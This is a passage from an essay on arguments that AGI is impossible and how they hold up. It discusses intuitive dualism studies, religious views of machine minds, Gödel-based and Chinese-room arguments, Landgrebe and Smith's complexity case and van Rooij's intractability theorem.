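Berent and Sansiveri (2025), in *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, used a timed sorting task to look for intuitive dualism. Participants saw a word such as "toe" or "belief" under a pair of headings and pressed a key to say whether it belonged to either. They recognised body words faster and more accurately when the other heading was "object" than when it was "stuff", the heading for things like water and sand. The choice of heading made no difference for mind words. In later experiments, pairing "mind" with "airy" helped people more than pairing it with "solid", even those who explicitly rejected dualism. The task measures associations between words, so part of the effect may come from how people talk about minds.

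Researchers disagree about where the intuition comes from. The psychologist Paul Bloom has proposed that it results from a clash between two systems that infants already have. One leads them to expect objects to move only when something touches them, and the other explains what people do by what they want. In his account, a hand reaching for a cup breaks the rule for objects, and people resolve the conflict by treating the mind as exempt from physics. In support of this, Berent has found weaker dualism in autistic people, who on average are less adept at reading other minds. But experience alone may be enough to produce the intuition. Berent and Sansiveri (2024), in *Davinci the Dualist*, put similar questions to two of OpenAI's older language models, which lacked these infant systems and had learned from text. The later one, a version of GPT-3.5, showed a clear dualist slant, rating thoughts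 as less likely than actions and emotions to show up in a brain scan.

None of this shows that the intuition is false. Physicists have shown that fire is made of matter, so we know that the childhood theory of fire is wrong, but nobody has an equally settled theory of consciousness. The finding does mean that a strong feeling that machines can't think is weak evidence that they can't, because people would probably feel that way even if machines could think. The feeling that a chatbot is conscious, after a long conversation with it, is also weak evidence. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes how people automatically infer consciousness from behaviour, both in AI systems and in one another.

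### Does dualism make people doubt AI?

Dualism could also have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks of minds as separable from brains should find it easier to imagine one in a machine. Forstmann and Burgmer point out that nobody is baffled by a television commercial with a talking shoe, and they call dualism a logical requirement for attributing minds to non-human things. It isn't a requirement, since a computationalist can attribute a mind to a machine because it runs the right program. But in cultures where people believe that spirits inhabit objects, a machine may be as good a candidate as a rock or a tree. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* includes this "spiritualism" among the ways people attribute minds to robots, and notes that roboticists have hardly studied it.

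Many people do attribute minds to machines. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two thirds of the people in one survey thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's score for pleasure and pain, which was close to a rock's, though it is easy to agree to "some degree". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that research on the subject has relied entirely on self-reports. Nobody has used a timed task like Berent and Sansiveri's to check whether people's gut reactions match what they say about chatbot consciousness.

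The nearest thing to a direct test is in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, a paper by the marketing researchers De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025). They randomly assigned 200 people to watch one of two videos, in which a professor argued either that the mind has non-material aspects that no machine can replicate, or that it consists of physical brain processes, which a machine can replicate. Participants then wrote about why the argument was likely to be true and rated, from 0 to 10, whether robots could eventually have conscious minds. The average rating was 3.02 after the dualist video and 6.36 after the physicalist one.

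That large difference suggests that people's beliefs about minds in general can change their beliefs about machines. But each video stated its conclusion about robots outright, so participants may have accepted the conclusion without adopting any dualism. Having to argue for a view also makes people more likely to endorse it immediately afterward. There was no third group that watched neither video, so we cannot tell which video changed people's views. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted.

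Two of the group's other experiments fit essentialism better. In one, people saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. When the researchers called her a human, participants rated her 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul. When they called her an advanced robot, participants rated her 1.68. In the next experiment, participants read that robots indistinguishable from people would be able to do everything human employees do. They still rated the robot 1.72 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, against 7.01 for the human. Participants who saw the robot or person as less of a living organism also gave lower ratings on these qualities. De Freitas and colleagues think people are partly motivated to favour their own species. These participants found it easy to imagine a robot with human-level abilities but thought it almost certainly had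 no mind, a view that is compatible with AGI being possible.

No known study measures both people's dualism and their beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving the same people the hamster task and Jones and Skiena's survey question about whether AGI is possible. If dualism leads people to deny that AGI is possible, those with the widest gap between their physical and mental ratings should deny it most often, and a distracting memory task should increase denials.

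Until someone does this, the best evidence is indirect and mostly unfavourable to a simple link. Dualist reactions seem to be very common, while probably no more than one in five American adults firmly reject the idea that AI will match people intellectually. An intuition that most people share can't by itself explain a belief that only a minority hold. It may still contribute by making that belief feel natural to people who have some other reason to hold it. It is a more plausible source of the view that a machine could do all the work of a mind without having one.

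### Dualism as social signalling

In *Mind-body dualism as social signaling* (2025), Matan Mazor, a cognitive scientist at Oxford, suggests that people may find dualism intuitive because they talk like dualists, rather than the reverse, as this section has assumed so far. Mazor argues that moral judgments rely on dualist ideas. Pain seems to matter because it is more than a physical process, and people seem responsible for what they do because they are more than their brains. Someone who talks as if minds were just matter may therefore come across as cold or untrustworthy, which gives everyone a reason to talk like a dualist. People are most convincing when they believe what they say, so they first deceive themselves into believing dualism.

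On this view, people decide whom they want inside their moral circle and then attribute consciousness accordingly, rather than the other way around. Descartes thought animals were automata, and he remarked that this cleared people of any crime in eating them. Mazor thinks denying consciousness to AI is comfortable today in much the same way. A person who insists that a machine could never really think may be expressing a judgment that software doesn't matter morally as people do.

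This would explain why denials so often have a moral tone, but it explains the experiments less well. People judging a hamster anonymously on a website have little to gain by seeming warm, and those quickly sorting the words "toe" and "belief" have even less. Managing an impression usually takes effort, so one might expect a distracting task to reduce dualist answers, but in Forstmann and Burgmer's study it increased them. Mazor can reply that the self-deception is thorough enough to work in private and without effort, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. He presents the theory as deliberately extreme and compatible with Bloom's, and he and the psychologist Lucius Caviola are testing some of its predictions.

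## Souls, mystery and the sense that thought cannot be built

People who firmly deny that a machine could match a human mind probably have some reason beyond the dualist intuition. Some believe on religious grounds that thinking belongs to the soul, which only God can make. Others appeal to no doctrine but feel that the mind is too mysterious for anyone to build, or that living people contain something no machine has. These ideas rest on different premises, although they are easy to lump together as mysticism.

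### What the Catholic Church teaches

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, compares human intelligence with AI. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes reasoning step by step from grasping a truth directly, and it attributes both to the whole person, body and soul together. AI researchers, by contrast, call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. The Vatican accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people in producing text and images, but concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

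With one premise added from the Catholic catechism (the second below), the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intellect and free will belong to a spiritual soul.
2. God creates each soul directly, and not even parents make the soul of their child.
3. So engineers cannot make one.
4. A machine without a soul can calculate, but it cannot think in the full sense.

The Vatican teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature, and denies that the soul is a separate thing housed in a body. Its view therefore differs from the intuitive dualism of the hamster experiments, and it gives Catholics an answer to Turing's remark that God could give a machine a soul if He wished. If a soul is what makes a living body the kind of thing it is, nobody can add one to a finished computer. An omnipotent God could presumably turn the computer into a living creature, but the result would hardly be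 a machine.

None of this rules out AGI. In a footnote, the Vatican considers a future AGI that appears truly intelligent and says only that it would "still remain functional in nature", meaning that it could do the work of a mind without having one. Other passages are harder to classify. The note says human thought "eludes programming", but also that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could later. It points out that AI has no body and does not grow up among other people, but engineers can put AI in a robot, so only the doctrine of the soul applies to every possible machine.

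The Vatican also teaches that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability, so an unborn child or an unconscious person has the same worth as anyone else. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would therefore not diminish human dignity. Catholics have less reason to want AGI to be impossible than people who think intelligence makes humans valuable.

Francis's successor took up the subject in the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about workers in industrial economies. The date suggests that he is at least as concerned with what AI does to people as with whether it can think.

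### AGI as an idol

William Dembski argues in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* that AGI is unattainable. He is a mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. He compares people who believe in AGI to the idol maker in the Book of Isaiah, who cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over some of the wood and worships what he carves from the rest. In his view, both revere something made by human hands above themselves and above God.

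Dembski says that AGI's power as an idol comes from people's faith that they can attain it, whether or not they can. His charge of idolatry therefore gives no reason to think AGI impossible, since people can build the things they wrongly worship, as the Israelites did with the golden calf.

Dembski knows this, and calls his essay mainly a philosophical and scientific critique. One of his arguments compares how much language people and machines need in order to learn. A child who heard 200 words a minute without ever sleeping would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, while GPT-4 learned from hundreds of billions or more. That is good evidence that children learn more efficiently, but a system that needs more data can still learn. Dembski also argued, when GPT-4 was new, that such systems "can't output anything fundamentally new". This year's mathematical proofs have shown that to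 be wrong.

### Traditions that leave more room for machine minds

In most Buddhist thought, a mind is a stream of mental events that passes from one life to the next, and no god creates it. In *Gentle Bridges*, a 1992 book of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama would not rule out such a stream entering a computer, if the computer could serve as a suitable physical basis for it. On this view, engineers cannot make a mind, but one might come to occupy a machine they have built. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori was more definite, writing in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment.

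Some evidence suggests that how widely people attribute minds varies with their religion. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* found that Buddhists and Hindus were among the most likely to attribute consciousness to animals, followed by atheists, agnostics and Christians, and then Muslims. The survey did not ask about machines, which people may judge differently.

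An open-minded doctrine does not guarantee that worshippers will take a machine seriously, either. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a robot preacher called Mindar. According to PsyPost's *Remarkable study examines the impact of real life robot preachers*, people who watched Mindar found it much less credible than a human preacher. They donated an average of 26% of their study payment, while those who watched the human donated an average of 44%.

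### The argument from mystery

People who would never mention souls often say that scientists don't understand the brain, so they can't possibly build one. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Nobody can build a thing without understanding how it works.
2. Nobody understands how the mind works.
3. So nobody can build a mind.

The argument that thought cannot be built because nobody understands the mind applies only to the present. To show that AGI will never be built, it also requires the premise that nobody will ever understand the mind. The philosopher Colin McGinn has defended something like that premise about consciousness. He thinks human minds may be unable to grasp the explanation, much as a monkey cannot grasp the idea of an electron.

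The second premise is broadly true, but the first is false. People brewed beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed, in the 1850s, that living yeast ferments it. A defender could object that brewers used yeast but didn't build it. The steam engine is a better example, because people made every part of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how engines turn heat into work. Newcomen did know that condensing steam leaves a vacuum and that the air then pushes the piston down. He could also tell whether a change had helped by seeing how much water came up.

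Machine learning requires even less understanding of the finished product, since engineers mostly cannot tell how a trained network gets its answers. The Vatican, though wary of AI, accepts that deep neural networks solve complex problems by processes that are hard to understand. If the first premise were true, nobody could have built these networks.

A weaker premise is more plausible: people who want to build something need a way to tell whether they are getting closer. For most intellectual work they have at least a rough test, since they can check a proof or see whether a program runs. Nobody has a comparable test for consciousness. The mystery is therefore a serious obstacle to deliberately making a conscious machine and knowing that one has succeeded, but a much smaller obstacle to AGI.

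*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. Someone who thinks that a good judge has to feel things, and that nobody will ever build a machine that feels, has a reason to deny AGI. But few people seem sure that such a machine will never be built. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience and a 60% chance that it will have it by 2100. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that it never will.

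Mystery is also a poor basis for certainty, because if nobody knows what produces thought, nobody knows whether silicon can. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing only parts pushing one another, with nothing to explain a perception. In Dembski's modern version, people carry out an algorithm by opening and closing an enormous number of doors, and he finds it "bonkers" to suppose that the doors could be conscious. That does sound absurd, but a visitor to an enlarged human brain would also see cells passing chemicals to one another and no thoughts. A dualist can answer that the brain doesn't do the thinking, but then the argument depends on dualism rather than mystery.

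### The missing ingredient

Some people who call the mind mysterious also name what a machine would lack, such as a spark or a life force. Dembski borrows a version of this argument from the biologist Michael Denton, who put it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. Living things copy themselves, change form and regrow lost parts. Denton asks his readers to imagine chopping a jumbo jet into random pieces and watching each one grow into a small but complete jet. Some microorganisms can regrow from pieces in this way. Dembski concludes that AGI will remain elusive and may be impossible in practice.

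Vitalists, who believed that life depends on a force or principle that lifeless matter lacks, used almost the same example. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole, smaller larva. He could not conceive of a machine that would become two whole machines when cut in half, and he came to attribute the result to a non-physical agent he named entelechy. Biologists later found that embryos can do this because each cell carries a full set of genes and the cells signal to one another as they develop. No machine of Driesch's day could do the same, and he wrongly inferred that no mechanism could.

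Denton's argument has the same weakness, and the abilities he lists also have little to do with intelligence. A newt can regrow a leg but can't do arithmetic, so a machine might do arithmetic, and everything else people do with their minds, without being able to regrow anything.

The comparison with vitalism works less well for consciousness. As the philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out, vitalists doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce. Once biologists had explained how living things do this, nothing was left for vitalists to explain. A complete account of everything a brain does might still leave people asking why any of it feels like something. The usual definitions of AGI treat intelligence as what a system can do, so the comparison is fair for intelligence.

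A proposed extra ingredient can turn out to be real, so vitalism's failure doesn't rule out every such proposal. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism as mechanical motion, but eventually had to accept the electromagnetic field as an additional ingredient. They accepted it because it came with equations that predicted radio waves before anyone had produced them. The physicist Roger Penrose is at least trying to identify an ingredient of that kind when he proposes that the brain relies on physics no computer can imitate.

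Dembski thinks people receive insights from an outside source, as a radio receives music. He likens this to what computer scientists call an "oracle", an imaginary device that gives a program answers from outside. His main example is the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who spent weeks on a problem, put it aside to travel, and found a solution came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. Poincaré himself took such moments as a sign of long unconscious work beforehand, and a computationalist would agree.

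Dembski argues that machines have no oracle except us, and that they stagnate without one. He cites research on "model collapse", in which AI models get worse when they learn from text written by other models. The effect is real, but only when models learn from that text indiscriminately. AlphaZero, a program that Dembski also discusses, became superb at chess by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules determined which games it had won.

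A non-physical ingredient also counts against AGI only if it affects behaviour, since otherwise a machine without it could still do everything that people do. If it does affect behaviour, some brain cells must fire in ways we would not expect from physics alone, and neuroscientists have found no such cells. Dembski suggests that information could enter through quantum events, whose individual outcomes physics does not determine. This is hard to rule out, because a message can look exactly like random noise, but he has no observation that supports it.

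### Are religious people more doubtful about AI?

If religious teaching leads people to deny AGI, religious people should deny it more often than others. Most of the available research instead measures how they feel about AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious also tended to see AI as more of a threat. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* describes an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults, in which practising Christians were more likely than other Americans to expect AI to do more harm than good. These worries are not evidence that religious people think AGI is impossible, since people don't usually fear things they think will never work.

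A finding that thinking about God makes people more accepting of AI failed to replicate and is best set aside. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to take recommendations from AI. The recommendations ranged from films to dental treatment, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments and found effects close to zero.

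*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* reports an experiment in which people who had just written down reasons to believe in God attributed more mind to a robot than people who had written down reasons not to. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the theological objection. The result may have little to do with God, though, since arguing against any widely held belief might have the same effect.

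Religion and automation may also be connected in the other direction. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, ran five studies:

| People studied | Measure of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Industrial robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% per decade where robots were common and barely changed where they were rare |
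| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots | A fall of about 3% per decade where growth was high, and no clear change where it was low |
| 69,021 New Zealanders over 11 years | Importance of programming in their occupation | 45% lower odds of believing in God for each standard deviation of exposure |
| 238 employees of an Indonesian factory over three weeks | Exposure to AI at work | More exposed workers were later less religious (r = −0.24) |
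| 1,400 people in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI instead of other sciences | Religious conviction 0.71 points lower |

The first four are correlations, although the researchers controlled for many other possible causes, such as national wealth and, in New Zealand, work in other sciences. Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms, and few programmers in 2009 worked on AI. People with weaker faith may also be more drawn to programming. When Jackson and colleagues followed 5,542 New Zealanders and compared each person with themselves over time, the link remained but was slight, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (1 would mean no link). The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it asked people directly whether each advance had strengthened or weakened their conviction, which may have hinted at the expected answer.

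Its participants also associated AI less with the laws of nature than they did advances in medicine or biology, and this weaker association statistically accounted for the whole difference in conviction. In a smaller study by the same group, 76 business executives who spent a day at a seminar on AI came away more inclined to think that automation lets people "break" the laws of nature. So a sense of mystery doesn't always make people doubt machines, and some people seem to find AI itself a little supernatural.

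### The charge that belief in AGI is a faith

Dembski thinks the believers in AGI are the religious ones. Kurzweil expects people to live for ever by uploading their minds to computers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI!", and the company's head, Sam Altman, has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky". Dembski compares such believers to sects that keep predicting the end of the world and explaining why it hasn't come. The Vatican similarly worries that people who look to AI for meaning will end up worshipping their own work. Some users have already moved in this direction. Zheng et al. (2026) write in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that millions of people have talked to chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even as gods.

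Belief in AGI does resemble religion, but the resemblance is little evidence about whether AGI is possible. J. Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic bomb test Trinity with a religious poem in mind, and later said the explosion had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture, but these associations had no bearing on whether the bomb worked. Not everyone who expects AGI sounds like a convert, either. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, think it will probably arrive this century.

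A fairer test of whether someone holds a belief as a faith is whether any evidence could change it. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, so that prediction can soon be checked, though Dembski jokes that he followed *The Singularity Is Near* with *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as if he kept postponing the date. Kurzweil's hope of living forever is much harder to check. Dembski predicts that AI will never achieve AGI but that people will use it to fake AGI. Such fakes exist (he mentions a computer-generated video of a robot playing table tennis, with over 100 million views), but anyone who expects them can dismiss a real AGI as another fake. Elsewhere in the essay, Dembski does say he would be impressed by a robot that could speak English, drive safely, learn new board games, and do plumbing and electrical work.

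## The reasoned arguments that AGI is impossible

Some people who deny that AGI is possible appeal neither to a soul nor to a sense of mystery, and several of them think the mind is entirely physical. Most of their arguments are replies to a short argument on the other side:

1. A human brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can imitate any physical system as closely as anyone needs.
3. So a computer could imitate a brain, and do whatever intellectual work the brain can do.

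The claim that computers can imitate any physical system goes back to 1985, when the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite one. He meant a quantum computer, because he had shown that an ordinary computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. An ordinary computer can approximate them, though often very slowly. Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle, but nobody has found a physical process that clearly violates it either.

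The argument doesn't show how to build the imitation, or that it would run at a useful speed or be conscious. Opponents dispute the argument on different grounds. Dualists deny that a physical brain does the thinking. Penrose denies that computers can imitate all of physics. Searle accepts that a computer could behave as a person does but denies that it would understand anything. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that nobody can ever obtain the equations and measurements the imitation would need. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is computation but argues that training on human data can't find the right program in any reasonable time.

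### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier shows that minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could churn out theorems one after another. The argument runs like this:

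1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the mathematical truths that a certain mathematician could ever prove. Call its formal system F.
2. Gödel gave a recipe for writing a mathematical sentence, G, which is true if and only if F cannot prove G.
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then F cannot prove G.
4. So G is true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, so she knows that G is true.
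6. She can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same goes for any other program.

The mistake is in the claim that she knows G is true. She has learned from Gödel only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and F is a program that can prove everything she ever could and might run to millions of pages. Experts have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

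Penrose answered that mathematicians do know their considered methods are sound, even if they occasionally make mistakes. Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematician is a machine, so the contradiction is no evidence that she isn't one. The theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and people often contradict themselves. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

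Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the gap they describe would be hard to notice. Mathematicians can derive nearly everything they have published from one standard set of axioms, and a computer can use the same axioms.

If the argument were sound, it would show that no digital computer could fully match a human mathematician, but it would not rule out every machine. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose thinks human thought may well be a kind of computation, though one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) cannot carry out. If Penrose has found the right physics, engineers could presumably learn to use it in a machine.

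### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and hands back the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a language program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

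The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, and perhaps the understanding belongs to Searle, the rulebook and the boxes together. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would have two separate sets of abilities in one head, and that his honest report in English that he understands no Chinese doesn't settle whether the other set includes understanding it.

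Much of the story's force also comes from how small a process we imagine. We picture a man leafing through a book, but a large language model does billions of multiplications for each word it produces. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, the man would need more than thirty years to do a billion. It isn't obvious whether a process that large could involve understanding, and our sense that the room clearly contains none may come from picturing a much smaller one. This weakens the argument without refuting it, because Searle can still ask why more rule-following of the same kind should produce understanding.

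Searle's Chinese room argument is compatible with AGI, although people sometimes cite it as proof that AI will never do a particular job. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if his argument is sound, it shows that a machine could do all the intellectual work of a person without understanding any of it. He makes the same point when he remarks that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Searle also did not rule out thinking machines. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as saying that human bodies, including brains, are machines. Searle objected to the idea that a program alone is enough for thought.

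### The mathematics of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2022, in two editions of a book, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe founded an AI company and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They reason that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from a complex system, in which the parts keep influencing one another, energy flows in and out, and the range of possible outcomes keeps changing. They say mathematicians can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no computer will ever reproduce what a mind does.

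The technical core of their case is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes all her money on each toss of a coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's money by 0.9, so someone with average luck loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the mean after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, because a few players win enormous sums, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

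A model trained on past examples is guaranteed to perform well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are never stable enough for this, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good results later.

Engineers who deploy these systems run into this difficulty all the time. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail, and a process can be non-ergodic and still be modeled mathematically. The coin game is non-ergodic, for example, and anyone can simulate it in a few lines of code. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the game is far simpler than the systems they have in mind, but then their argument has to depend on that added complexity rather than on non-ergodicity alone.

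People also have to learn from the past and act in a world that keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain copes with non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they say this ability is what intelligence is. They also describe themselves as strict materialists. The brain gained this ability without anyone writing down a complete model of the world or of the brain, so they need to explain why nothing manufactured could do the same.

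Landgrebe and Smith answer the argument from physics by saying that to simulate a particular brain, someone would have to specify the starting quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment they exchange energy with. Surely nobody will do that, but Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that nobody needs to. He distinguishes emulating a person, or reproducing the inner workings in detail, from simulating one, or getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only the results, and only to a standard within the range of human ability. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have reliability guaranteed by mathematical proof, which no human driver has. A partial model may even work better than a full one, since a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would never take off.

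Rapaport also notes that "cannot" might mean either that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully or that nobody ever could. The book asserts the latter and likens it to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Rapaport finds no proof in the book, only a long survey of methods that fall short and the opinion of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. To him this is like arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

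His reply doesn't show that AGI is possible. In 2023 he doubted that statistical learning would produce AGI without help from other methods, and if he was right, someone still has to invent those methods.

Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever be an AGI. Yet they also write that simulating a brain could be possible in principle without contradicting them, because they argue that nobody can get the necessary models. If sound, their argument would therefore show that AGI can never be built in practice, which for anyone trying to build one is much the same as being impossible in principle.

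Landgrebe and Smith report that when OpenAI examined 138 problems in a popular programming test that a strong model had often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and that some models could recite the test's reference solutions from memory. They concede that bad tests do not show that machines lack the ability, but they also predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". They published this prediction on October 9, 2026, and by the end of November AI systems had written several famous proofs that no one had written before. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics belongs to the orderly "logic systems" that they have always allowed computers to handle, but their prediction covered new sequences of every kind.

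### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues, who include both cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offer an actual theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data on what people do in different situations contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She draws examples from a distribution *D*, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. She then has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

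Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would pass as human. The program has to beat that chance by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success can't shrink faster than that either.

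This requirement is very weak, and the theorem states that she cannot meet it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method can solve it in polynomial time, because the time needed soon becomes enormous as the problem grows.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the puzzle's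 samples instead of on human behaviour, then test the best program it found on fresh samples. If that program beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if not, there almost certainly isn't one. She would have solved an NP-hard puzzle quickly, which is supposed to be impossible.

The phrase "supposed to be" refers to the theorem's complexity assumption. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. This belief is usually written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Because the learning method draws random samples, the proof relies on a slightly stronger assumption, NP ⊄ BPP. This means that no fast program can solve certain problems in NP, even if it may make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer.

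In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. Solving one means determining whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true.

The refutation does not affect the theorem. Although the hypothesis implied that P ≠ NP, P ≠ NP can be true without it, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still take far more than polynomial time. For example, a method that needs 2^√*n* steps is subexponential, but for *n* = 10,000 it needs about 10³⁰ of them. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result would not show that P equals NP. The result also has little practical effect, because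 Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Anyone who had used the hypothesis to argue that the computation needed for learning must grow exponentially would have to drop that argument, but the theorem does not state that the growth is exponential. The episode is still a reason to be a little less sure of unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

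The problem with the theorem is that van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a fast program can generate, including ones that no human has ever produced. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could be excellent at learning what people do and useless at Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is highly structured; for instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn *everything*, which computer scientists have more or less known since the 1980s.

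Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by applying the proof to other tasks. None of its mathematics depends on the data being about people, so one could also use it to "prove" that labelling photographs from ImageNet, or even telling bright pictures from dark ones, is intractable. Neural networks have done well on ImageNet since 2012.

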